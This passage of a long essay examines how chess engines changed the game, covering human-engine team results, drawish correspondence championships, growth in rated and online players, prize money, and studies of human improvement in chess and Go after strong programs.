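Both error measures leave out positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead.

The main comparison was between 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines from the same years. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have taken about half of the top places. Freestyle entries took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 on move matching, but slightly less than half of the top places on both error measures.

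Much of the difference came from engine matches played for the CEGT rating list. These made up about half of the engine performances and had a much lower average error than engine games in other competitions. They also allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, which was more than the freestyle tournaments allowed, so the error measures compared teams partly with engines that had more time to think.

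Move matching has a different weakness, which is that it counts a harmless departure from the judging engine's choice the same as a blunder. A team that plays a move when several engines choose it will probably match another engine's choices too, even if the team's moves are no better than those of the best engine it consulted. That could explain why teams led clearly on move matching but did not make smaller errors.

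The choice of judging engine also matters. In an earlier version of the study, Regan used Rybka 3, an engine from August 2008. Many freestyle teams had used older versions of Rybka, so they might have scored well simply by playing Rybka's moves. He later switched to Stockfish 4, which no team could have used because it came out in 2013. Only its ancestor Glaurung existed at the time. But Regan also added engine games from the five years after the last freestyle tournament, and these included stronger programs, one of them a close relative of Stockfish 4. He thought this biased the wider comparison against the teams, though they still led on move matching.

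Any engine used as a judge can also wrongly score a deep idea as an error. Stockfish 4 rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less time than the players could spend. Regan argues that a shallow search can still measure the overall quality of play, just as a net that most particles slip through can still be used to compare how densely they fill different bodies of water. That may be true of averages, but Stockfish would be least reliable on moves where a person had seen further than the engines. The study suggests that teams played about as well as engines alone, but it does not establish that they played better.

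### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

Freestyle players had an hour or two for a game. Under the standard rules of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), players have 50 days for every ten moves and may use engines throughout. If people can still improve on engines, these conditions should give them the best chance.

Yet decisive games have almost disappeared from the world championship final. The figures below come from Nickel (2015) in *Correspondence Chess*, ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*, and the federation's official reports (Tani 2025, 2026).

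| Final | Began | Finished games | Decisive games | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26th | 2010 | 135 | 25 | 81.5% |
| 27th | 2011 | 136 | 16 | 88.2% |
| 28th (as of June 2015) | 2013 | 121 | 12 | 90.1% |
| 29th | 2015 | 136 | 13 | 90.4% |
| 33rd | 2022 | 136 | 10 | 92.6% |
| 34th (as of August 2026) | 2024 | 54% of the total | 0 | 100% |

All ten decisive games in the 33rd final were losses for Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion who died during the event. Nobody won a game by playing better chess, and ten people shared the title.

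Champions' winning margins had been shrinking for decades. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses. The winner of the 24th, which began in 2009, had six wins and no losses, according to ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*. Dronov won the 29th with three. The American Jon Edwards won the 32nd in 2022 with a margin of two, and says one of those wins came from a clerical error. MercerMe's *Hopewell resident is correspondence chess champ* reports that four players tied on nine points and a tie-break put Edwards first.

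Edwards denies that he won because he had the best computers. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he says that people inspired and directed the long-term manoeuvres in his recent games and computers checked them. He considers engines weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked. He told Carter (2023), in *GM Jon Edwards, 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, that he chose his openings accordingly. With White he aimed for fixed pawn structures and kept the pieces on the board, and with Black he looked for the quickest safe draw.

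Edwards gives examples in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), including an older game in which engines of the time recommended castling. That would have left him a pawn ahead, but Black could then have blocked the dark squares and drawn. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an endgame he could win, though the win was too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate.

Edwards drew his game against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final. He had a four-step plan to lure one of Black's pawns forward, where it would no longer help the defence. Getting the pawn to take one step took him 37 moves. He thought he could force the next step, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50. He tried something else, and the game ended on move 119. Even if his plan was better than anything the engines proposed,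 he might also have drawn by copying them.

Draws are difficult to use as a measure of what people contribute because they become more common as players make fewer mistakes, whether a person or an engine finds the moves. The same happens in games between engines. The Spectator (2022) points to a similar trend in ordinary chess, where 75 per cent of the games in the 1886 championship match were decisive, compared with less than 25 per cent of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches.

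In the computer-chess forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) joked that the early draws were no wonder with "17 SF versions playing", meaning 17 copies of Stockfish. Uri Blass replied that he thought every player checked moves with Stockfish, but he doubted that they always played its choice, since several moves can keep a position drawn. If Blass is right, people may still be making many of the decisions, but these no longer affect the results.

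The federation's players have looked for ways to make the results matter again. In 2015 the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel proposed awarding ¾ of a point for stalemating an opponent, or for finishing with an extra bishop or knight against a bare king. In *Not all draws are the same*, he reports that by November 2025 about 98 per cent of games in many tournaments were draws. He was then starting a trial of a system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, which divides the points 3–1 instead of 2–2 when one side ends a drawn game with more material. Another new event starts games from unbalanced openings, as engine testers do. One of its players, quoted in *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025), was pleased that nearly all the games would have a winner.

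People still play correspondence chess, and entries for the championship's preliminary round rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026. But the federation could not find 17 qualified players willing to take part in the 34th final, so it started with 15. Results still separate players in ordinary chess, where they compete without engines, but have largely stopped doing so in the top correspondence championship, where engines are allowed. Rank among people therefore seems to have kept its value in chess partly because most tournaments ban engines.

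### Whether people still add anything

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, divides AI's progress at a task into four stages. At the subhuman stage, machines do the task worse than people. At the human stage, they do it better than many people. At the superhuman stage, they beat the best person, but a person using a machine may still do better than the machine alone. At the ultrahuman stage, nobody can improve the machine's results, and human interference may make them worse.

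Gwern thinks chess has reached the ultrahuman stage. In a comment reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), he writes that "the centaur era lasted barely a decade". He thinks it would have been even shorter if researchers had kept working seriously on computer chess after Deep Blue. He thinks it was obvious that engines would keep improving, so he criticises Cowen and Kasparov for treating human-engine teams as a lasting arrangement, and Cowen for using them to reassure people about jobs.

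By then Cowen had partly changed his mind. In *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), written after new results from AlphaZero, he called teams "a loser right now". But he thought they might come back. There was only one AlphaZero, and once several such programs existed, they would sometimes disagree. A person might then be useful again for deciding which to investigate further.

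Correspondence players can now consult several strong engines, including Leela and the versions of Stockfish that use neural networks, but a larger share of games in the top finals now end in draws. Deciding between engines when they disagree has not restored a visible advantage, at least in games that start from the usual position.

One of the two claims in this dispute is that a team need not be worse than its engine, because the person can always play the engine's move. If the team has the same engine, hardware and thinking time, this is true almost by definition, apart from copying errors. Such errors do happen, as Edwards's win from a clerical error suggests, and Blass half expected one to produce the only win of the 33rd final.

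The other claim is that people who override the engine will lower their score on average. Suppose a good override adds g to the expected score, a bad one costs h, and the person is right with probability p. Overriding helps only if

p × g > (1 − p) × h

If g is 0.02 points and h is 0.10, the person has to be right more than five times in six. As engines improve, they leave fewer mistakes to correct, so g shrinks while a bad move can still lose the game. In a position that is already safely drawn, a better move may gain nothing. A sensible person would then override the engine less and less often, until the team played almost exactly like it.

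The evidence that people no longer add anything to engines is weaker than confident statements suggest. The PAL/CSS tournaments ended in 2008, before the strongest engines existed. Correspondence finals match teams against other teams, and draws hide whatever the people add. Edwards's account is some evidence that people still contribute, but he chose the examples himself, and nobody replayed those games with the engines alone. A fairer test would match a team against its own engine, running alone on the same hardware, from unbalanced openings. Testers could also measure the person's contribution by how much extra computing the engine needed to match the team.

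### A temporary period

The history fits the idea that teams are stronger than both people and machines only for a time. Early engines were too weak to help a grandmaster much. Once they could catch tactical errors, a person who understood long-term plans and an engine that calculated accurately made up for each other's weaknesses. Such teams could work even before engines overtook the best human players. As engines got better at planning, the person had less to add.

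Writers disagree about when teams of people and engines stopped being stronger than engines alone. Coey (2026) says the best teams outperformed both people and engines from 2005 to around 2014, and extends the idea to other occupations. Gwern puts the end somewhere between 2011 and 2020, and The Algorithmic Bridge puts it in 2020. Edwards describes a human idea that beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion in 2017, and wrote in 2023 that it was still possible to outdo the engines in 2021.

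These dates don't necessarily conflict, because the period may have ended at different times in different kinds of chess. In a freestyle game, a person had a few minutes at most to improve on an engine's choice. A correspondence player could spend weeks on one position and months preparing an opening, so people probably remained useful longer in correspondence chess.

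## Counts of players, audiences and prize money

Fischer's claim that chess is more popular than ever is true of online play and, by a smaller margin, of membership in the United States federation, which is close to its record. The claim is harder to support for audiences and prize money. Most of the clear growth came long after 1997, with the largest jump in 2020.

### Rated players

FIDE's rating lists, published since 1971, are the longest international record of who plays serious chess. OlimpBase, an archive of the early lists, shows 22,742 players in January 1997. By 2025 the standard list, which covers slow games, had 502,209, according to ChessBase's *Chess Statistics Today* (2025).

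Much of that 22-fold increase comes from a change in who qualifies. In 1997 the list had a minimum rating of 2005, roughly the standard of a strong club player. By July 2012 the minimum was 1000, as Doggers points out in *FIDE Statistics Suggest That Chess Is On The Rise*. Lowering it brought in many people who already played. The average rating on the list fell from 2134 to 1954 in seven years, below the old minimum, according to a newspaper column reposted by Chess Daily News.

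The years around the Deep Blue match are easier to compare, because OlimpBase records no change in the minimum between 1993 and 2001. Serious players did not leave the game or take it up in unusual numbers after the match. The list grew by about 16 per cent a year in the four years before January 1997 and about 14 per cent a year in the three years after.

FIDE's list also keeps people who have stopped playing, and marks them inactive after a year without a rated game. Every January, the blog Chess for All Ages counts all the players on the list and those marked inactive, as in *FIDE Rating List* (2019) and *FIDE Rating List* (2025). The last column below gives the total minus the inactive players.

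| January | On the list | Marked inactive | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 296,000 | 134,000 | 162,000 |
| 2019 | 325,000 | 157,000 | 168,000 |
| 2020 | 354,000 | 181,000 | 173,000 |
| 2021 | 362,000 | 174,000 | 188,000 |
| 2022 | 377,000 | 228,000 | 149,000 |
| 2023 | 405,000 | 253,000 | 152,000 |
| 2024 | 440,000 | 265,000 | 175,000 |
| 2025 | 486,000 | 292,000 | 194,000 |

The 2021 row is suspect because it shows the number of inactive players falling in a year with very few tournaments. In the other rows, the number of active players fell during the pandemic, but by 2025 it was about 12 per cent higher than in 2020.

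The whole list has not outgrown its earlier trend either. Migla found in *Rating analytics* that it gained 29,517 players in the year to December 2019. At that pace it would have reached about 501,000 by January 2025, slightly more than the actual total. The list has grown faster since the pandemic than before it, adding 46,000 players in 2024 even though FIDE introduced a new minimum rating of 1400 that March (ChessMonitor, *History of FIDE ratings*, 2024), which keeps weaker newcomers off the list.

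The number of grandmasters passed 1,000 in 2006 and stood at 1,284 when the column on average ratings appeared. The United States had 69 then and 111 in 2025. But players keep the title for life, so the total would rise even if the number of active grandmasters stayed the same.

Doggers summarises a FIDE report on tournaments up to 2013. The number of open events rose by 37 per cent over the period the report covered, and players completed almost a million rated games in 2013. Small invitational tournaments became rarer that year, possibly because they depend on sponsors and the financial crisis had hurt sponsorship.

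### Members of national federations

Membership figures are unaffected by the changing minimum, because anyone who pays can join. The United States has the most useful series. The figures up to 2010 come from *USCF members by year*, a forum thread that copies them from Wikipedia, and the later ones come from US Chess' *Promotional Memberships Report* (2025).

| Date | Members of the US federation |
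|---|---|
| 1995 | 81,808 |
| 2000 | 85,396 |
| 2005 | 82,846 |
| 2010 | 76,812 |
| February 2020 | 94,948 |
| April 2021 | 51,777 |
| February 2024 | 117,716 |
| June 2025 | 111,898 |

Membership of the American chess federation fell by 10 per cent between 2000 and 2010, the decade in which engines clearly overtook people. Attendance at the US Open fell from 543 players in 2006 to 379 in 2008, according to Chess Daily News' *The serious downward trend* (2008). But the federation's scholastic director told UPI (2006) that school chess was having "a real resurgence", with 45,000 members aged 18 or under. Children made up more than half of the members, and if their number was rising while total membership fell, adults must have been leaving.

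Nothing in these figures shows that engines drove the adults away. Some may simply have moved to playing online, which needs no membership.

The federation's membership was already growing again before the pandemic. After tournaments stopped, it fell by 45 per cent in little more than a year, to a level last seen in 1983, according to US Chess (2023). It then recovered to well above its old record. In its annual report, US Chess (2023) also announced record numbers of over-the-board games for April, May and June of that year. Membership in June 2025 was 31 per cent higher than in 2000, while the country's population had grown by about a fifth.

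European figures are less dramatic. Germany's federation had about 93,000 members in 2023, only 3,000 above its ten-year average, according to Chess Tigers' *Deutscher Schachbund gewinnt 5000 neue Mitglieder*. France had 88,041 licensed players in May 2026, according to the Fédération Française des Échecs' *Effectifs bruts saison 2026*.

The English Chess Federation (2025) counts each graded game once for each player. This count rose by 31 per cent between the 2012–13 and 2018–19 seasons, but slow games grew by less than 2 per cent, so nearly all the increase came from faster chess.

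### Accounts, users and games online

Chess.com, the largest chess site, usually advertises its number of accounts, which passed 100 million in December 2022 and 250 million in early 2026, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026). Accounts outnumber active players because some people have several and many try the site once and never come back. The company's quarterly *The Board Report* (2026) gives an average of 9.7 million daily users for January to March 2026, which is less than 4 per cent of the accounts.

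Daily use has also grown far less than the number of accounts, which has more than doubled since January 2023. *Chess Boom Hits New Heights With 1 Billion Games Played In February* (Watson, 2023) reports that the site had already reached 10 million users in a day that month. That figure was a peak and the recent one is an average, but daily use clearly hasn't doubled.

Counts of games also need care, because some include games against the computer. Watson reports 1.06 billion games for February 2023, or about 38 million a day, compared with 13.5 million a day in 2022. But 45 per cent of the February games were against the computer, which leaves about 21 million a day between people. *State of Chess*, Chess.com's summary of a company broadcast, gives 23 million games between people for 17 February 2026. If that was a typical day, play between people had grown by roughly a tenth in three years.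 *The Board Report* gives a total of 2.6 billion games for the first quarter of 2026, or about 29 million a day. That is up 14.5 per cent on a year earlier but well below the 38 million a day of February 2023.

The free, non-profit site Lichess is smaller, but it publishes every rated game, so anyone can check its figures. These are its yearly totals for standard chess.

| Year | Rated games on Lichess (millions) |
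|---|---|
| 2013 | 3 |
| 2016 | 78 |
| 2018 | 266 |
| 2019 | 437 |
| 2020 | 814 |
| 2021 | 1,123 |
| 2022 | 1,093 |
| 2023 | 1,181 |
| 2024 | 1,113 |
| 2025 | 1,114 |

Lichess users now play about three million rated games a day, roughly three times as many as FIDE rated in the whole of 2013. Most of these online games are much shorter than tournament games. The site's busiest month was March 2023, and its users played about 5 per cent fewer games in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. Online chess has therefore kept nearly all of its gains from 2020 and 2021, but it is still growing only on some sites.

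### Watching with an engine on the screen

*The Board Report* gives a total of 3.9 million hours watched for Chess.com's broadcasts in the first quarter of 2026. That would be 24 minutes per daily user over the three months, so watching official broadcasts is a minor activity compared with playing. Readership of the site's chess news fell by 62 per cent in a year while the number of games rose. Many people who play a lot of chess apparently don't follow the professionals closely.

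The 2026 world championship match also started quietly. Gukesh Dommaraju of India, the youngest champion in history, began defending his title against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan in Geneva on 24 November. IANS's *Quietly flows in World Championship clash as Gukesh defends title against Sindarov* (2026) said the match had "crept onto us without a whimper", unlike earlier matches, which had feuds and scandals.

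Viewers can watch far more top-level chess than they used to. Lichess relayed 952 tournament games in January 2020 and 25,362 in January 2026. Nearly all of them come with Stockfish's evaluation of each position, which broadcasts commonly show as a bar beside the board. The bar fills with white or black as that side gains the advantage.

A game in the Lichess archive shows how engine evaluations help spectators follow play. At a 2025 tournament in New Zealand, Nigel Metge, rated 1885, played the grandmaster Gabor Nagy, rated 2469. The Elo formula gives Metge an expected score of about 3 per cent. After 24 moves by White, Nagy was ahead by the equivalent of three and a half pawns, by Stockfish's evaluation. He then moved the wrong rook, which cut his lead to 1.35, and a queen move on the next turn cut it to zero. Few people watching could have spotted either mistake unaided, but anyone could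 see the evaluation change. The game ended in a draw 44 moves after the queen move.

If the audience in 1997 had been able to see a modern engine's analysis on screen, they would probably have known at once that Kasparov was resigning a drawn position. Spectators can now know more about the position than either player, and can wait to see whether a player finds the best move.

The engine's evaluation doesn't explain why a position is good or bad, and it assumes perfect play from then on. Stockfish may rate a position as equal when a person would almost certainly lose it, because only one difficult move holds the draw at each turn. Viewers who trust the evaluation bar too much will see blunders where a strong commentator would see a reasonable choice under pressure.

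Engines have had much less success as entertainment. Chess.com has run its own engine championship for years, but every event that *The Board Report* lists under its coverage for the quarter was between people. The list is only indirect evidence about audiences, but it shows which events the company thought worth promoting.

People like playing against engines, especially weakened ones with a personality. Watson reports that a cat-themed bot called Mittens went viral in January 2023. Its successor, modelled on the basketball player Luka Dončić, played more than 10 million games within weeks.

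### Prize money

Gukesh and Sindarov are playing 14 games, according to Defector's *It's Time To Find Out If Gukesh Dommaraju Is Still A Champion* (2026). The prize fund is $2.5 million, and each win earns a player $200,000 of it, according to UZA's *Sindorov va Gukesh o‘rtasidagi jahon chempionligi bahsining mukofot jamg‘armasi ma’lum* (2026). UZA reports that after a close match the champion would receive $1.3 million and the loser $1.2 million, though the bonuses for wins seem to imply a wider gap.

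The present world championship prize fund is more than twice the $1.1 million that IBM put up for the 1997 rematch, but American consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, so the two are worth about the same in real terms. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, which would be about three times the present fund after inflation. The prize for the world title is still large, but the boom in playing has not raised its real value.

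Newer events have added to what top players can earn. Chess.com's Champions Chess Tour, a series of fast online tournaments, had a prize pool of $2 million in 2023. In 2025 chess joined the Esports World Cup, a large video-game festival in Saudi Arabia, and Magnus Carlsen won the $250,000 first prize.

Much larger sums come from people who play for fun. Chess.com's yearly income, reported in Sherwood News' *How the Chess.com empire makes more than $100M a year*, is at least forty times the title match's prize fund.

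### How many people live from playing

Probably only a few dozen people earn a good living from prizes alone. A simple model shows why. Suppose the top earner makes $1 million a year, which is plausible given a title match worth over $1 million to each player about every two years. Suppose also that earnings fall in proportion to rank, so that the player ranked r earns

E(r) = $1,000,000 / r

The tenth player would then make $100,000, the twentieth $50,000 and the fortieth $25,000, before paying for travel and coaching. Two thousand players would share about $8 million, and the top ten would take more than a third of it.

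The real distribution may be flatter or steeper, and prizes aren't the only income from playing. Clubs in some European leagues pay fees, some governments pay stipends, and $25,000 buys more in some countries than in others. Given all this, the number who make a living mainly from playing might be in the low hundreds. That is still a small share of grandmasters, and most of the others need to teach, write, stream or do other work.

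Chess.com alone employs 668 people, quite possibly more than can make a living from playing. Some of the best-known careers in chess also depend less on results than they would have in the past. Levy Rozman, who never became a grandmaster, had 5 million YouTube subscribers when Sherwood News described the business, while Nakamura, a far stronger player, had 2.3 million. The growth of chess has thus created work for people who entertain and serve amateurs, but has done much less to increase the number who can live by winning games.

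### What caused the boom

The monthly Lichess figures help separate some of the proposed causes by date. In January and February 2020, the site hosted 40 per cent more games than a year earlier. Some of that growth must have come from other sites, but the increase shows that online chess was expanding before the pandemic.

Lockdowns then raised the number of games from about 1.5 million a day in February 2020 to 2.4 million in April, an increase of about 60 per cent. The number stayed near that level until October. On 23 October Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a fictional chess prodigy. Monthly games rose 36 per cent, from 70.6 million in October to 95.9 million in January. Online chess usually increases in winter, but the rise over the same months in the other years from 2019 to 2026 was between 3 and 16 per cent.

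The pandemic and the series probably each caused a large, lasting increase. The effect of the series is less certain, because many countries went back into lockdown that winter. The effect of streaming is even harder to isolate. Popular streamers brought in new players, but they also gained viewers because so many people had just taken up the game.

Chess.com's surge in early 2023 seems to have been partly specific to the site. Watson credits a widely shared photograph of the footballers Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo over a chessboard, a cheating controversy and Mittens. Erik Allebest, Chess.com's chief executive, credits 15 years of work on the game's image. If public interest in chess had risen generally, Lichess should have grown at a similar rate. Its daily games in February 2023 were only 17 per cent above the 2022 average, while Chess.com reported that its own had almost tripled.

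A similar check casts doubt on a more recent explanation. Chess.com links its growth in early 2026 to *Queen of Chess*, a Netflix documentary about the Hungarian grandmaster Judit Polgar, and the site's new registrations were up 24 per cent on the year before. But games on Lichess were down 5 per cent in February 2026.

Of the proposed causes, only cheap engines are directly connected to Deep Blue. They have improved online chess. Lichess used more than 100 years of processor time to turn its users' games into six million puzzles, and anyone with a browser can have Stockfish check a game for free. But engines arrived too early to have started the boom. Home computers were running engines stronger than the world champion by about 2006, and American membership kept falling for several years afterward.

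Most players also seem to use engine analysis sparingly, since only about 6 per cent of the games in the Lichess database include it. A program of ordinary grandmaster strength would catch nearly all of a beginner's mistakes, and the popular bots play far below that level. If engines had stopped improving just short of Kasparov's level, websites could still have offered much the same puzzles, coaching and opponents.

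The growth after 2020 therefore shows only that engine superiority did not prevent a boom when other causes came along, not that Deep Blue's victory or the engine superiority that followed helped chess. The flat years before 2012 also don't show how much engines harmed chess, if at all, because nobody knows how many people would have played then if the world's best player had still been human.

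## How engines changed human play, from game records

In 2010 Kasparov objected to the footrace comparison because engines, unlike cars, change how well people perform. Game records mostly support him. The best chess players have made better moves since they got strong engines at home, though the improvement was gradual and engines were probably only one of its causes. In Go, a similar change came within months.

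Ratings alone can't show whether human play has improved, because they compare players with their contemporaries. If everyone improved equally, ratings would hardly change. Researchers therefore use a modern engine to grade moves from different decades, much as Regan did for the freestyle tournaments.

### Grading people with an engine

The two usual measures of play, move matching and average error, can rank players differently. In this invented example, two players each make four moves in level positions, and the engine estimates each move's loss in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn).

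| Player | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move matching | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 75% | 50 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 25% | 7.5 |

Anna matched the engine three times and then lost two pawns' worth of advantage. Ben matched it once, but he almost certainly played better.

Both grades can also improve when people play more like the engine but no better. Suppose an engine rates a bishop move at +0.30 and castling at +0.28, and people win equally often with either. Players who used to castle study with the engine and switch to the bishop move. On that turn, their rate of matching the engine's choice rises from 0 to 100 per cent and their error falls slightly, yet they win no more games than before. The engine's ratings are also based on perfect replies, so it may give a lower rating to a move that is hard for a human opponent to answer.

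Memorised moves are another difficulty, because a player who learns 20 moves of engine analysis at home and repeats them in a game is graded on the engine's work. Researchers usually leave out some of the opening, but top players often prepare beyond that point.

### Better moves over a century

The longest record comes from *Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020), which used Stockfish 8 to grade about 24,000 professional games played between 1890 and 2014. The games involved 4,294 players, of whom 20 were world champions and the rest their opponents (Medical Xpress, 2020). The study excluded memorised "book moves", according to Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition*.

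According to ChessBase's summary of the results, *Chess and scientific research*, players improved until about age 35 and then levelled off. At any age, later generations played better than earlier ones. The quality of play rose over the whole period, and sharply in the 1990s, when many players got access to chess programs. But Medical Xpress notes that modern professionals play far more games than their predecessors, which could account for some of the long-run improvement.

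Strittmatter and colleagues attribute the gains more to cohort effects, in which people born later play better throughout their careers, than to period effects, in which players of all ages improve in the same years. This is the pattern we would expect if engines mainly help people who are still learning the game.

Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, notes that the improvement speeds up for players born after about 1980, and attributes this to their being young enough to still be learning when superhuman chess programs reached every home. The dates don't quite fit, because home engines overtook the best human players in about 2005 or 2006, when someone born in 1980 was already in their mid-twenties. As teenagers, these players had engines that were strong but still weaker than the world champion. They also had large databases of games and, before long, the internet, so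 the chart can't show how much the engines contributed.

A sample of champions and their opponents is also rather narrow. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) instead took the 20 highest-rated players in each year from 1985 to 2021, the top 20 under age 20, and the top 20 over 65. They graded these players' slow tournament games with Stockfish 16, skipping the first ten moves and everything after move 60. That left 11.6 million decisions, about half of them by the opponents.

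The very best players improved from the mid-1990s until the early 2010s, without a sudden jump. Between 1995 and 2010, their share of engine-approved moves rose by only about 2 per cent, compared with more than 8 per cent in the champions study. Bilalić and colleagues suspect that the different samples explain the gap. The smaller figure seems the better guide to elite chess as a whole, because it doesn't depend on whom the champions played.

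The top juniors improved sharply in about 1999. They had grown up with home computers, while the leading adults had mostly learned from books and coaches.

Over the 37 years, the top players' accuracy also tracked the rating of the best engine they could buy, with a correlation of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two things that rise over the same decades will be correlated. The researchers call their evidence for the effect of engines in the 1990s largely circumstantial.

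### Chess computers as training partners

A stronger test compares players who could get chess computers with similar players who could not, and the Cold War made one possible. Commercial chess computers went on sale in the West in 1977, but a trade embargo kept them almost entirely out of the Soviet Union until about 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compared Western European and Soviet players from 1970 to 2000, using data on about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games.

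The two groups showed no systematic difference in how they developed before 1977. Western players then did better than their earlier records predicted, and the difference disappeared after 1989. Access to chess computers raised ratings by about 11 Elo points on average. Under the Elo formula, an 11-point gain on an equal opponent raises a player's expected score from 50 to 51.6 per cent.

That is a small effect, but it is an average over all players in Western Europe, including those who never used a chess computer, because the researchers knew where players lived but not what they owned. The effect was concentrated among players weaker than the best machine on sale that year. As the machines improved, they became useful to stronger players.

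Isolated players gained the most, and the benefit was smaller in countries that held many chess events relative to their number of players. Western players also entered fewer tournaments once they had access to engines, which suggests that some had been playing in them partly for practice. Kramnik later listed the modern tools he had lacked as a boy in Russia, including strong sparring partners that "never get tired".

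Early machines repeated the same opening moves with White, so people usually played White against them. If training with machines caused the improvement, players should have improved more in their own games with White. They did, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Average error over all games also fell, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The evidence that training with machines helped therefore comes mainly from ratings and the results of games between the two regions.

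Players with access to chess computers were less likely to turn an opponent's serious mistake into a win. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because the computers rarely made the careless errors that people make, so players who trained with them got little practice at exploiting such errors.

The main weakness of the comparison is that much else changed in 1989. Soviet players could travel and meet Western opponents more easily, and state support for chess began to collapse. The differences between strong and weak players in the same region are therefore more convincing evidence than the convergence after 1989, because politics should have affected both groups.

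### Go after AlphaGo

The change was much more abrupt in Go than in chess, with professionals going from having no useful program to having a superhuman one in about a year. Until 2015 the best Go programs played like amateurs. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading professionals, and in February 2017 a free program called Leela became the first publicly available one that was stronger than any person.

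*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023; final version January 2025) graded the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional Go games from 2015 to 2019. It measured how far the player's winning chance after each move, as estimated by the engine Leela Zero, fell below the chance given by the engine's own best move. The average shortfall was 2.47 percentage points per move before February 2017 and 0.756 points smaller afterwards, a reduction of about 30 per cent. Moves that fell ten or more points short became a third less common.

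Players had no access to programs during these games, so they must have learned the better moves beforehand. They had shown no such improvement after a version of Crazy Stone, an earlier and much weaker program, came out in 2015. That counts against the idea that professionals only needed more practice games.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried to find out whether professional Go players had learned to play better or only to play like Leela Zero. They used another program, KataGo, to rate 5.8 million moves played by professionals from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play was almost flat for 66 years and rose steeply after 2016.

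About 40 per cent of the moves matched KataGo's first choice. When the researchers excluded these, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose on moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position that no professional had faced before. It rose too on moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

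Players also became more adventurous. The researchers identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen in earlier professional games, and this move began to come earlier. Before AlphaGo, such novel moves were worse than other moves by about 0.61 percentage points of winning chance, but afterwards the difference was 0.09 points. Professionals had apparently learned from the programs that many moves they used to avoid were good.

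These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't fully distinguish better play from engine-like play. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, or the first choice of the program the player trained with. Choi and colleagues found that players increasingly chose moves from Leela Zero's top five as well as its first choice.

Game results are useful evidence because they don't depend on an engine's evaluation of the moves. Professionals who were under 27 when Leela came out improved more than older ones, and their winning rate against the older group rose from 53.1 to 58.5 per cent. Some of that may be ordinary ageing, since the younger players were approaching their prime over the five years studied while the older players were moving past theirs. The estimated gain was 2.4 percentage points after adjusting for other differences between the players.

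Bilalić and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Shin and his co-authors followed Go players serving in the South Korean army, the nearest thing to a control group because they could not use the new programs. These players did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The soldiers presumably also had less time to study and fewer strong opponents, but the result makes it harder to argue that Go players would have improved without the programs.

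Human chess play made no comparable jump when neural-network engines arrived. Bilalić and colleagues found no gain among the top players after 2017, and the top 20 and the juniors both played somewhat worse in 2020 and 2021. They suggest shorter time limits and the pandemic as possible reasons. By then leading chess players had been training with superhuman engines for more than ten years, so stronger engines gave them little new to learn, whereas Go professionals had gained access to superhuman play all at once.

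### Who gained most

Young players gained most in nearly all of these studies. In *AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity*, Yamamura and Hayashi (2022) examined professional shogi games from 1968 to 2019 and found that the spread of strong programs narrowed the gap between more and less gifted players of the same age, but made winning rates fall faster as players got older. They had win and loss records but no data on who used the programs, so other changes in professional shogi could have contributed.

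The record for the youngest chess grandmaster fits the same pattern. Bobby Fischer, later world champion, set it at 15 in 1958, and it stood until 1991. Sergey Karjakin lowered it to 12 years and 7 months in 2002, and Abhimanyu Mishra to 12 years and 4 months in 2021. Children can also now qualify for the title at far more tournaments, so the record overstates how much faster they learn.

In the chess of the 1970s and 1980s, only players weaker than the machines benefited much from them. The new Go programs were stronger than everybody, and professionals at every level improved. The size of their errors fell by up to 45 per cent among the top tenth of players and up to 49 per cent among the weakest, so the gap between them narrowed a little.

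Access also varied by country. Go players in Japan improved less than those in China and South Korea. Choi and colleagues interviewed an expert who said that the Japanese regard Go as an art form and were slower to adopt the programs.

Kasparov argued that engines let countries with few coaches produce prodigies, because a child could now have a top-level opponent at home. His example, Magnus Carlsen of Norway, is awkward because Kasparov was coaching him at the time. Gukesh is also a difficult case, since his early trainer, the grandmaster Vishnu Prasanna, has said that he kept Gukesh away from engines until Gukesh was a grandmaster. Engines can replace a sparring partner fairly well, and the Cold War comparison supports that part of Kasparov's argument. But they show a player which move is best, not why, and the very best juniors still seem to find someone who can explain it.

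Rank among human players still mattered after engines arrived, but engines affected who ranked highly. An older professional who played as well as before would have fallen behind younger ones who trained with engines.

### What players took from AlphaZero

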